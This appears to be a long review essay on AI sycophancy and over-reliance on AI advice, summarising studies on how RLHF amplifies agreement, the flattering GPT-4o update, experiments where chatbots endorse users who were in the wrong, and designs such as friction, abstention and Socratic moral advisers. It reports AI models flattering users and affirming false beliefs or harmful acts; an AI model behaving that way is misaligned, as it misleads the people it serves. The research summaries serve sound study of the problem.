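Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that the human feedback used to train AI assistants can favour replies that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Raters may find a supportive reply kinder, or may share the user's mistake.

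Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the later steps can turn a small bias into a large one. In the most common model of raters' choices, the probability that they prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ depends on the difference between the two reward scores, $r(y)$ and $r(y')$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

If training works perfectly, it changes the probability of each reply from $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ to

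$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high-scoring replies.

As an invented example, suppose a user has a false belief and the model can give only two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model agreed 30% of the time before this training, it will agree 39% of the time afterwards with $\beta = 1$ and 76% of the time with $\beta = 5$. But if it agreed only once in a thousand times before, it will still agree less than 1% of the time, even with $\beta = 5$. Training therefore has the largest effect on questions where the model already gave both replies fairly often.

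Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's wrong answer to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they produced 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on these questions and rarer on the others.

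Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 30%, but not reduce it. They proved that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in agreement, but they did not train a model with it. Developers would also need a program that recognises agreement, which is difficult when a reply only implies it. They would have to know which beliefs are false too, and nobody can look up whether the woman was right to leave the dinner.

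A developer can produce sycophancy by accident. Jason Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose agreeable AI"), recounts how OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the rewards that limited sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button.

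OpenAI built a chatbot that flattered users, though nobody had directly chosen how much it should agree with them. Its level of agreement was still a design choice, because OpenAI chose which ratings to use and how much weight to give them, and could reverse that decision.

### What agreement does to a user's judgement

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, with human advisers. They measured how often replies that took a clear position explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did.

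That average covers three collections of messages. The first contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Humans endorsed the user in 39% of these, and the models' rate was 48% higher. (The paper's chart suggests that this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.) The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the writer in 51% of them. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

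These percentages count only replies that explicitly endorsed or criticised the user. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so most did neither.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, again on the side the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales. All the differences are statistically significant.

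| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
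| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to consult the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Yet people trusted these replies more and were more eager to use the AI again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

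Neither a warm, human-like tone nor the claim that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to how far it changed people's judgement of the conflict, although people gave higher ratings to replies they were told a human had written. The effects were stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective, and many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

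The sycophantic replies may have influenced users partly by omission, since they were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reply about traffic can similarly leave out who pays.

The effects on judgement were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Those participants' judgement is also harder to fault, because some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. The Reddit forum had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones.

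Many people consult chatbots about serious matters. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, in which 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449 people, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in making a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey had no question about whether the AI had simply agreed with what they already wanted to do.

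### The unmodified chatbot

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no condition in between. The gap in the table could therefore come from endorsement making people more self-righteous, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues did try "neutral" replies, but people often read them as agreement. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain how this can happen. If a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the chatbot offers suggestions without questioning X, it implicitly accepts X.

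An alternative is to use an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Lee describes a 2026 experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in which Braden Hall and William Hart did this. Their 438 participants each chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model that the researchers had not modified.

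People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in greater depth. Hall and Hart treat this as a sign of greater cognitive engagement, meaning people worked harder to think through and explain the problem. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

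Longer replies are an imperfect sign of better thinking, because people may write more just to defend themselves when a chatbot contradicts them. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and they studied a single conversation about one kind of problem.

The result for the unmodified chatbot matters most for the question of neutrality, because this chatbot was not a neutral baseline. The experimenters left it alone, but its developer had already trained it on people's preferences, and if those people liked agreement, the chatbot would tend to agree. A researcher who compared only the validating and unmodified chatbots might have concluded that validation makes no difference, when both were validating the user.

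The *Science* experiments support this reading. Cheng and colleagues set their sycophantic chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models did, so it was close to what people were already using. This doesn't rule out some other kind of neutral baseline, which is the subject of a later section.

### How the user's wording changes the answer

How much a chatbot agrees also depends on how the user writes. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers rewrote each question in ten other ways, such as "Couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds", "I believe that…", "I am convinced that…" and "The user believes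 that…", along with negative versions.

They sent all 440 messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15, based on signs such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements, beliefs and convictions scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Of these three forms, plain statements produced the least sycophancy, beliefs produced more, and convictions produced slightly more than beliefs. Writing in the first person ("I believe") also produced more sycophancy than writing about "the user", though this difference was much smaller than the one between questions and statements.

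Part of the large gap may come from the measure itself. A neutral question does not reveal the user's view, so a grader would find little excessive agreement in the reply. Scores were also mostly low, with a median of 1 out of 15 and a maximum of 11. Still, the models could have responded to "I am convinced that…" with more caution, and on average they did the opposite.

Dubois and colleagues used this finding to develop a remedy: changing the user's statement into a question before answering it. They tried this in two ways and compared both with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". The table gives estimates from a statistical model, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy. The last column shows them as the odds that a reply scores above any given level of sycophancy, with the odds for no remedy set at 1.

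| What happens before the reply | Estimate | Relative odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 1 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The same model first rewrites the message as a question | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A separate model rewrites it and passes on only the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The separate model probably works best because the user's beliefs never reach the model that replies. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, less than the plain instruction did.

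Hiding the user's opinion can remove information the chatbot needs. If a man writes that he is convinced his neighbours are poisoning him, a chatbot that receives only the question "Are the neighbours poisoning him?" misses his conviction, which is the most important part of the message. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, particularly on medical and mental health topics, and could produce evasive replies where someone needs clear guidance. They tested single artificial messages with no human participants, so they do not know how rewriting would affect a long conversation.

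Users can apply the same idea themselves. In its summary of the research, the UK AI Security Institute recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". But *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that the question "Are you sure?" can lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

### Whether newer models agree less

In 2026 tests by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that developers had made progress. Replies about medicine and mental health were also less sycophantic than those about hobbies and relationships. But in October 2026, Hall and Hart reported that a popular chatbot still affected people much as a validating one did.

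In another 2026 study that Lee describes, Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech found that there was still a lot of sycophancy to remove. They ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs in order to please the user reduced replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own answers brought the reduction to 77%. The users were simulated, so the study does not show that the instruction would protect real people.

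*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's sycophancy varies with how people access it. Researchers often send messages to a model through a programming interface, while most of the public uses an app or website. A low sycophancy score in a laboratory test may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves for the public.

### Comfort, agreement and challenge

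Some people enjoy a chatbot's agreement even when they recognise it as sycophancy. TechRadar quotes a user who finds AI sycophantic but says "it gives me dopamine hits", while its writer finds the same behaviour off-putting. Agreement can also help when someone has had a terrible day and may need comfort first. Lee concedes that a chatbot that began by arguing with them could be accurate but cruel. Dubois and colleagues recommend making exceptions to their remedy when people want reassurance.

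However, a chatbot can comfort someone without endorsing what they did. "That sounds like a horrible evening" acknowledges the woman's feelings about the dinner and leaves open whether she should have walked out. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement changed people's judgement but a warm tone did not, so in principle a chatbot could stay warm without automatically endorsing what users did. Developers may find the two harder to separate in training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites a paper in *Nature* that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

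Constant challenge is no better than constant agreement as a general policy, because a chatbot's reply is uninformative if it doesn't depend on whether the user is right. The Reddit results show how weak the evidence from an endorsement can be. Suppose a user has an even chance of being in the right. If a model endorses 51% of users who are in the wrong, its approval should raise the user's confidence only from 50% to about 66%, even if it also endorses every user who is in the right.

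Challenging users also favours one side. If a woman writes that she is planning to leave a violent husband, a chatbot that routinely asks her to consider the other person's point of view is pressing her to stay. A chatbot that would help a bully might harm someone who already apologises too readily. Lee concludes that users need the evidence they have overlooked, whichever side it supports. A chatbot could present that evidence as an objection, or ask a question that leads the user to find it.

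Lee wants companies to let users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, and to make it hold back from agreeing by default when someone is seeking counselling or facing a decision. Companies have little commercial reason to do this if customers prefer the agreeable version. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct sycophancy and want regulators to consider requiring tests for it before release.

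Users who want to be challenged can ask for it without any change to the default. Lee suggests that they first ask for the strongest objection to their own view, or list the options without saying which they prefer. The woman who left the dinner could describe the evening without defending herself and ask how her sister might see it.

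## When advice appears and how much effort it asks

A chatbot replies only when someone writes to it, but other AI advisers give unrequested advice. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and office software may display a recommendation before the user has formed a view. The makers of such systems choose whether advice appears automatically or on request, and whether it comes before or after the user's own attempt. They also choose whether the system always gives advice and how much work users must do to get an answer. All these choices can affect users before they read the advice.

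### Fewer people admit that they don't know

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people who are unsure of an answer still say so, instead of guessing, when an AI's answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

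In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

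| How the AI's answer reached people | Money at stake? | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
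| Displayed automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Displayed automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Displaying the answer had much the same effect as offering it on request. The request button held back very little advice, because people in the middle experiment pressed it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake. With money at stake, they pressed it for 4.5 and got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, so they would lose more money under the middle experiment's payment rule, an average of 6 cents a question compared with half a cent.

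The AI must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%. People with AI were also much more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence. Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without AI, when no money was at stake, and 73.5 compared with 37.7 when money was at stake.

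Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that after reading a fluent answer, people require less evidence before they feel able to give one themselves. As in Benk and Miller's word puzzle, people may instead have required as much evidence as usual but counted the AI's answer as part of it. The researchers did not name the model. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so people used to those systems had some reason to expect a right answer.

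The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so they could measure the harm of relying on it but not the benefit. The same readiness to accept an answer would have raised people's scores if the model had been reliable. The experiments also don't show whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

### Following right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the benefit and the harm together. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as a sum, but still do the reasoning.

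Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A chatbot based on GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

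In the first experiment, participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so some who followed the tempting wrong answer would have given it anyway.

The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret, because it includes the puzzles for which people never opened the chat. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If people used the chatbot in the same way however reliable it was, their accuracy would be

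$$31.5\% + p \times 39.5\%,$$

where $p$ is the proportion of its answers that are right. This equals 45.8% when $p$ is about 0.36, so access to the chatbot would help on average if it were right more than 36% of the time. At 90%, people would solve about 67% of the puzzles. In the film experiments $p$ was close to zero.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not detectably fall among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

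Shaw and Nave then tried to change this behaviour. A 30-second limit for each puzzle made people less accurate, but there was no clear evidence that it made them worse at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to follow. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people given neither payment nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart and weren't just rejecting more advice. The experiment cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Few people get such feedback after asking a chatbot for advice about their lives.

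"Surrender" is also an interpretation, because these results, like the weight of advice, do not show whether people deferred to the chatbot or found its explanation convincing.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or a required pause before a diagnosis, to interrupt hasty judgements. Psychologists call these devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea to AI advice before chatbots became common.

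Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, in one case with a note when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation in different ways:

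- **Deciding first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Waiting:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Asking:** participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary designs. They also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time against 8%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

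Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones, both well above the 42% without AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. Accuracy in those cases works out to roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without. The margins of error are large enough that there may have been no loss, but Adam and colleagues found a similar loss when they replaced instructions with flags.

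Deciding first also takes time, which users may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water supply and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay defending their decision on the offer, using seven documents of mixed quality, such as a leaked estimate of the costs and a birthday interview with the company's founder. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none.

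The researchers gave points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of whether a source was trustworthy, and deducted points for mistakes. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start wrote the best essays, scoring an average of 3.8, compared with 2.75 for people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, those who began without the chatbot tended to do better. They also gained much more from the extra time than people who had the chatbot from the start.

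Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Those who got it only for the last third of the time wrote more balanced essays than people without it and made about as many arguments. This is some evidence for letting people work alone first and then showing them what they may have missed. But the scores measure how many good points an essay contained, which a chatbot can supply quickly, and not whether anyone made a better decision about the water.

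People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so users may not notice which arrangement helps them.

### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

A system can also withhold its advice altogether. Developers have trained language models to abstain when an answer is likely to be wrong, and some models decline certain questions to avoid taking sides. A model that declined the film questions would have left people free to admit that they didn't know either. To do this, the model would have to detect when it doesn't know the answer, which language models do unreliably.

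Withholding advice can also affect how people treat the advice they get later. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants made a choice, saw a message from the AI and could then change their answer.

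Roughly half of the participants had an AI that advised on every decision. The others learned in advance that their AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

The results depended on how good participants thought they were with money. Among the 115 who rated their financial skills most highly, the acceptance rate was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with selective advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a fall that could be due to chance. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two effects nearly cancel out in the overall average. A company that looked only at the average across all its customers might conclude that selective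 advice made no difference.

When the self-rated experts' first answer was wrong, their acceptance rate with constant advice fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. With selective advice it went from 60.6% to 67.2%, a rise too small to distinguish from no change. The silences therefore seem to have prevented a loss of interest, but they did not make these participants more open to advice than they had been at the start. Participants' responses to the silences depended on their belief in their own skill, and were not predicted by how well they actually did on their first answers.

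Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden with selective advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6), and the others reported no difference. But in the researchers' own analysis, the reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which the experts' acceptance was higher.

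Another possible explanation is that confident people in the comparison group may have tired of the constant AI's suggestions. When the selective AI gave no advice, the constant AI recommended the other, equally good option, even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but this analysis involved few people.

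In this experiment, the researchers withheld advice at random, so silence carried no information about the question, but participants could not know that. Someone who believes that an AI gives advice only when it has something useful to add may take silence to mean that their first choice was fine. The system's makers influence that interpretation by explaining, or not explaining, why it is silent. Silence also leaves the user's first answer unchallenged, which helps people who were right but leaves other people's mistakes uncorrected.

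### Six ways of slowing a chatbot down

Designers call deliberate obstacles of this kind "friction". For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that each made users do more work. Twenty-four people used all six and an ordinary chatbot to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. They also wrote one paragraph without AI.

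After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out one of their own sentences from among three imitations. The table compares each design with the ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.0 for ownership.

| Design | What it required | Ownership | Clearly better recall? | Clearly better recognition? |
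|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Writing at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +1.92 | Yes | No |
| User Echo | Drafting an answer before seeing the reply | +1.04 | No | No |
| Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys to read the reply | +1.00 | Yes | No |
| Timer Lockout | Unlocking the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 | Yes | No |
| Less is More | Working with one sentence per reply | +1.38 | Yes | Yes |
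| Elenchus | Answering questions, with no answers supplied | +2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| No AI | Writing alone | +2.71 | Yes | No |

All six designs increased workload, frustration and the time people took. A paragraph took 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.6 with Think Multiplier. One participant said supplying 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off".

Of the six designs, User Echo comes closest to having users decide first, and it was the only one without a clear benefit for recall. Chen and Gero suggest that after people had drafted an idea, the chatbot could still give them a finished paragraph to adopt. The two designs that improved recognition never provided a finished paragraph. Users of Less is More had to assemble it a sentence at a time, and users of Elenchus had to write it themselves. Requiring effort at the start may not keep people involved if the system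 then does the rest.

Users' effort can also go into something other than the task. With Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, one participant focused on the sudden loss of information instead of developing ideas. Others found ways around the obstacles. One padded short requests to Think Multiplier with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written.

Writing without AI gave people a stronger feeling of ownership and better recall than any of the six designs, and on average it took less time than any of the friction designs. Someone who wanted only those benefits would have done better without the chatbot. Friction is worthwhile if the AI also contributes something, such as a better argument, but Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the paragraphs. A feeling of ownership also does not prove that someone has reasoned well, since people can feel that a bad argument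 is entirely their own.

### When the extra effort is worth it

Friction takes time on every decision, but it prevents over-reliance only when the advice is wrong. Its effect on accuracy can be written as

$$q\,g - (1 - q)\,l,$$

where $q$ is the proportion of advice that is wrong, $g$ the gain in accuracy in those cases, and $l$ the loss when the advice is right and friction leads people to reject it. The rough figures from the meal experiment are $g = 0.19$ and $l = 0.05$. With a quarter of the advice wrong, the net gain is about one percentage point. The gain disappears when about a fifth of the advice is wrong, and below that forcing people to think would make them slightly less accurate.

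Those numbers are too uncertain to apply elsewhere, but the formula shows why the case for friction changes as AI improves. If an adviser is wrong once in a hundred times, a compulsory pause before every recommendation will mostly delay good advice. The pause could still make sense when one mistake would be disastrous or when the user needs to learn how to do the task. A medical student and a doctor in a busy emergency department might reasonably want different settings of the same program.

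People also differ in how much they gain from forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier step of finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively). Forcing people to stop and think may therefore help most people notice a mistake, but help fewer work out what to do instead.

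Users' annoyance also limits what designers can achieve. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that kept only the designs its customers enjoyed could remove the ones that protected them from the AI's mistakes.

One compromise is to let users turn friction on and off. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted this, and one wanted questions while developing an idea but direct examples on request. Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had an optional Study Mode, which takes users through a problem in steps instead of giving the answer. An optional setting spares people effort they don't need. But as with optional fact-checking tools, the people who turn it on may be those already inclined to think, while people who are in a hurry and trust the AI may leave it off.

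## Asking the user questions instead of answering

A nurse learns that a colleague has given a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient came to no harm, the colleague is upset and nobody else knows. The nurse asks an AI adviser whether she should report the mistake. Philosophers were proposing "artificial moral advisers" for questions like this years before ChatGPT. Their proposals differ mainly in how much of the nurse's problem the machine would solve for her.

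### From verdicts to questions

At one extreme, the machine would solve the whole problem and the nurse would only have to obey. In 1995 James Gips suggested that machines could reason about morals better than people, because they are tireless, impartial and consistent, and that they should guide human decisions.

The adviser that Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018 would start from the nurse's own values. As Lara (2021) describes it in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, she would choose a version that fits her outlook, and the system would recommend what an "ideal observer" with that outlook would do. This imaginary observer knows all the facts, reasons consistently and has no personal stake. Landes and colleagues add in *Rage against the authority machines* that moral experts would build in limits to stop the adviser from recommending anything immoral.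 In a similar 2015 proposal by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, the nurse would rank values from a list, and the system would warn her when something like tiredness might be impairing her judgement.

Such an adviser might tell the nurse to have a quiet word with her colleague if she had put loyalty first, or to file a report if she had put patient safety first. Either recommendation would follow from her chosen values, but she would not need to understand how. Lara objects that the nurse would also have little reason to reconsider those values. He notes that Savulescu and Maslen acknowledged that their system could encourage deference more than deep reflection.

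In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that would leave the decision to the user. They modelled it on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs until they found the flaws for themselves. The assistant might ask the nurse why she wants to protect her colleague, what she means by "harm", and whether she would say the same about a colleague she disliked. It would also supply relevant facts, explain what the main ethical theories imply, point out contradictions and suggest how to carry out whatever she decided.

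Lara's 2021 version, SocrAI, keeps this method and adds virtual reality, so that users can experience a situation from someone else's position. Lara would not give SocrAI a human or animal form, or let it imitate emotions, because users might become attached to it and easier to manipulate. He thinks SocrAI would strengthen people's autonomy more than its rivals would, because it would teach people to decide instead of deciding for them, require their full participation, and be neutral about values.

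### What Lara means by neutrality

SocrAI would be neutral in that its designers would give it no substantive values, such as the view that honesty matters more than loyalty. It would have only procedural rules for reasoning: be consistent, use concepts precisely, get the facts right, avoid fallacies and consider how other people see the situation. Lara proposes this restriction because the nurse's conclusion would not really be her own if the designers' values had steered her towards it.

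Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, defend SocrAI as neutral only in the sense that it takes no position on what is right. They do not think that AI systems are free of values. An assistant could take no position and still make some conclusions more common among its users than others.

A sceptic might object that without a view about what is right, the assistant's makers could not tell whether a user had improved morally or had only become better at arguing. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would not survive good reasoning, which requires them to be consistent, conceptually precise and factually accurate. He accepts that several incompatible positions would survive, and wants the assistant to present as many of these as possible.

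Suppose the nurse believes that staff should report every mistake, but that she should not report her colleague's. To be consistent, she has to give up one of these beliefs, but logic does not determine which. She could decide to report her colleague, or decide that staff should sometimes protect one another.

One of Lara's requirements goes beyond good reasoning. He holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal point of view, which gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Many philosophers accept this, but others think that people owe something extra to friends, family or close colleagues because of the relationship. The nurse may be torn between these two views. An assistant that treats impartiality as a rule of reasoning favors one side of her dilemma, even if it never tells her to report anyone.

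### An argument for prompting thought

Landes and colleagues also favour the Socratic design. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An adviser improves people morally only if it gives them better motives.
2. Deferring to an adviser does not give people better motives.
3. An adviser's design affects whether people defer to it.
4. So an adviser that aims to improve people should prompt them to think, and should not act as an authority.

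The premise about better motives is largely a definition, which Landes and colleagues take from philosophers such as Thomas Douglas. He describes moral enhancement as something that can be expected to leave a person with morally better motives. On this view, someone who does the right thing only out of fear of punishment, or only because a machine recommended it, has not morally improved.

But people often want advice because they need to do the right thing, whether or not the advice improves their character. If the patient received the double dose ten minutes ago and is struggling to breathe, the adviser should tell the nurse to get a doctor immediately. The patient could die while the adviser asks her what she means by "harm", and has no reason to care whether she acts from duty or obedience. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that in urgent cases it can be wise to follow an expert you have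 good reason to trust. They add that a person who cares only about improving their own moral understanding is as much at fault as one who doesn't care about it at all.

Landes and colleagues can accept this, because their conclusion covers only advisers that aim to improve people. But that limits how widely their argument applies. Most people who ask a chatbot about a colleague's mistake are not asking it to make them more virtuous, and the decision often matters more to someone else than to them.

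Landes and colleagues give three reasons to think that deference does not improve people. Deference does not pass on understanding, and it deprives people of the practice in judging that builds good character. The third reason comes from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a community is more likely to find the truth and correct its authorities if its members think for themselves.

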